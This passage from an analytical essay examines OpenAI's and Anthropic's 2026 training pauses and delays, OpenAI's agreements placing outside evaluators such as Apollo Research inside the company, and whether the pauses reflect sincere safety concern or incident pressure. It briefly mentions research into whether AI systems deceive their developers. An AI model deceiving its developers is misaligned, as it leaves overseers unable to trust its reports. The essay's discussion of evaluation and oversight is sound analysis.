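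The two companies' later conduct gives some indication of how seriously they took their statements. The White House accord that followed did not limit anyone's speed. Anthropic's delay in November partly meets Sacks's challenge, since no law or agreement required it. Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay goes further than that.

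OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In his review *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they do not get the employee-level access Altman had promised. "Employee-level" had no agreed definition, which made it easier for OpenAI to offer less.

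### Two readings of the pauses

Developers may protect safety even when pay isn't tied to it because their leaders and staff care about it, or because written rules commit them to it. The Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's decisions in April and November favour this explanation, because none of them followed a public incident. OpenAI's conduct offers some support too. According to InfoCom, the company says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. If that is accurate, OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to agree to pause.

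On the other reading, developers act after visible harm, for short periods, when rivals face the same pressure. The summer pauses fit this description well. They followed breaches of real companies' systems, lasted weeks, and came when both OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents to explain. BP and Boeing also promised reforms after their accidents. A developer that kept training as before would have risked lawsuits and regulation, so a two-week pause may have cost less than continuing.

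A company that acts after an incident can still be sincere, because the incident also gives it new information. Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, told Axios that researchers had real concerns because the problem seemed "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Researchers who had underestimated a danger would want to slow down even if the public never heard of it. The July incident changed both what the developers knew and how much pressure they were under, so the timing doesn't show whether they acted out of concern about safety or because of the pressure.

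The short length of the pauses is also hard to interpret. According to The Next Web, former OpenAI director Helen Toner argued that a slowdown should last long enough to meet a safety standard, not for a fixed period. By that measure, an 11-day pause that repaired the faults would be better than a three-month pause that didn't. But OpenAI set the standard and decided when it had met it, so outsiders can't tell whether the repairs took 11 days or the company was unwilling to pause for longer.

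OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses were more than symbolic. They totaled 25 days, nearly a third of the roughly 11 weeks from mid-July to 1 October, though they covered different parts of its training. They were still far more limited than the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy contemplated. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that models behave as intended.

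Written rules influenced several of these decisions, but no link to pay is known to have influenced any of them. OpenAI had its Critical threshold, and Anthropic had exit criteria for its engineers and explicit limits on military use. However, the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the November delay depended mainly on executives' judgement. If a rival releases a much better model in December and Anthropic has not met its new standards by January, it will have to choose between a longer delay and a lower standard, and it will have no recent incident to help justify the delay.
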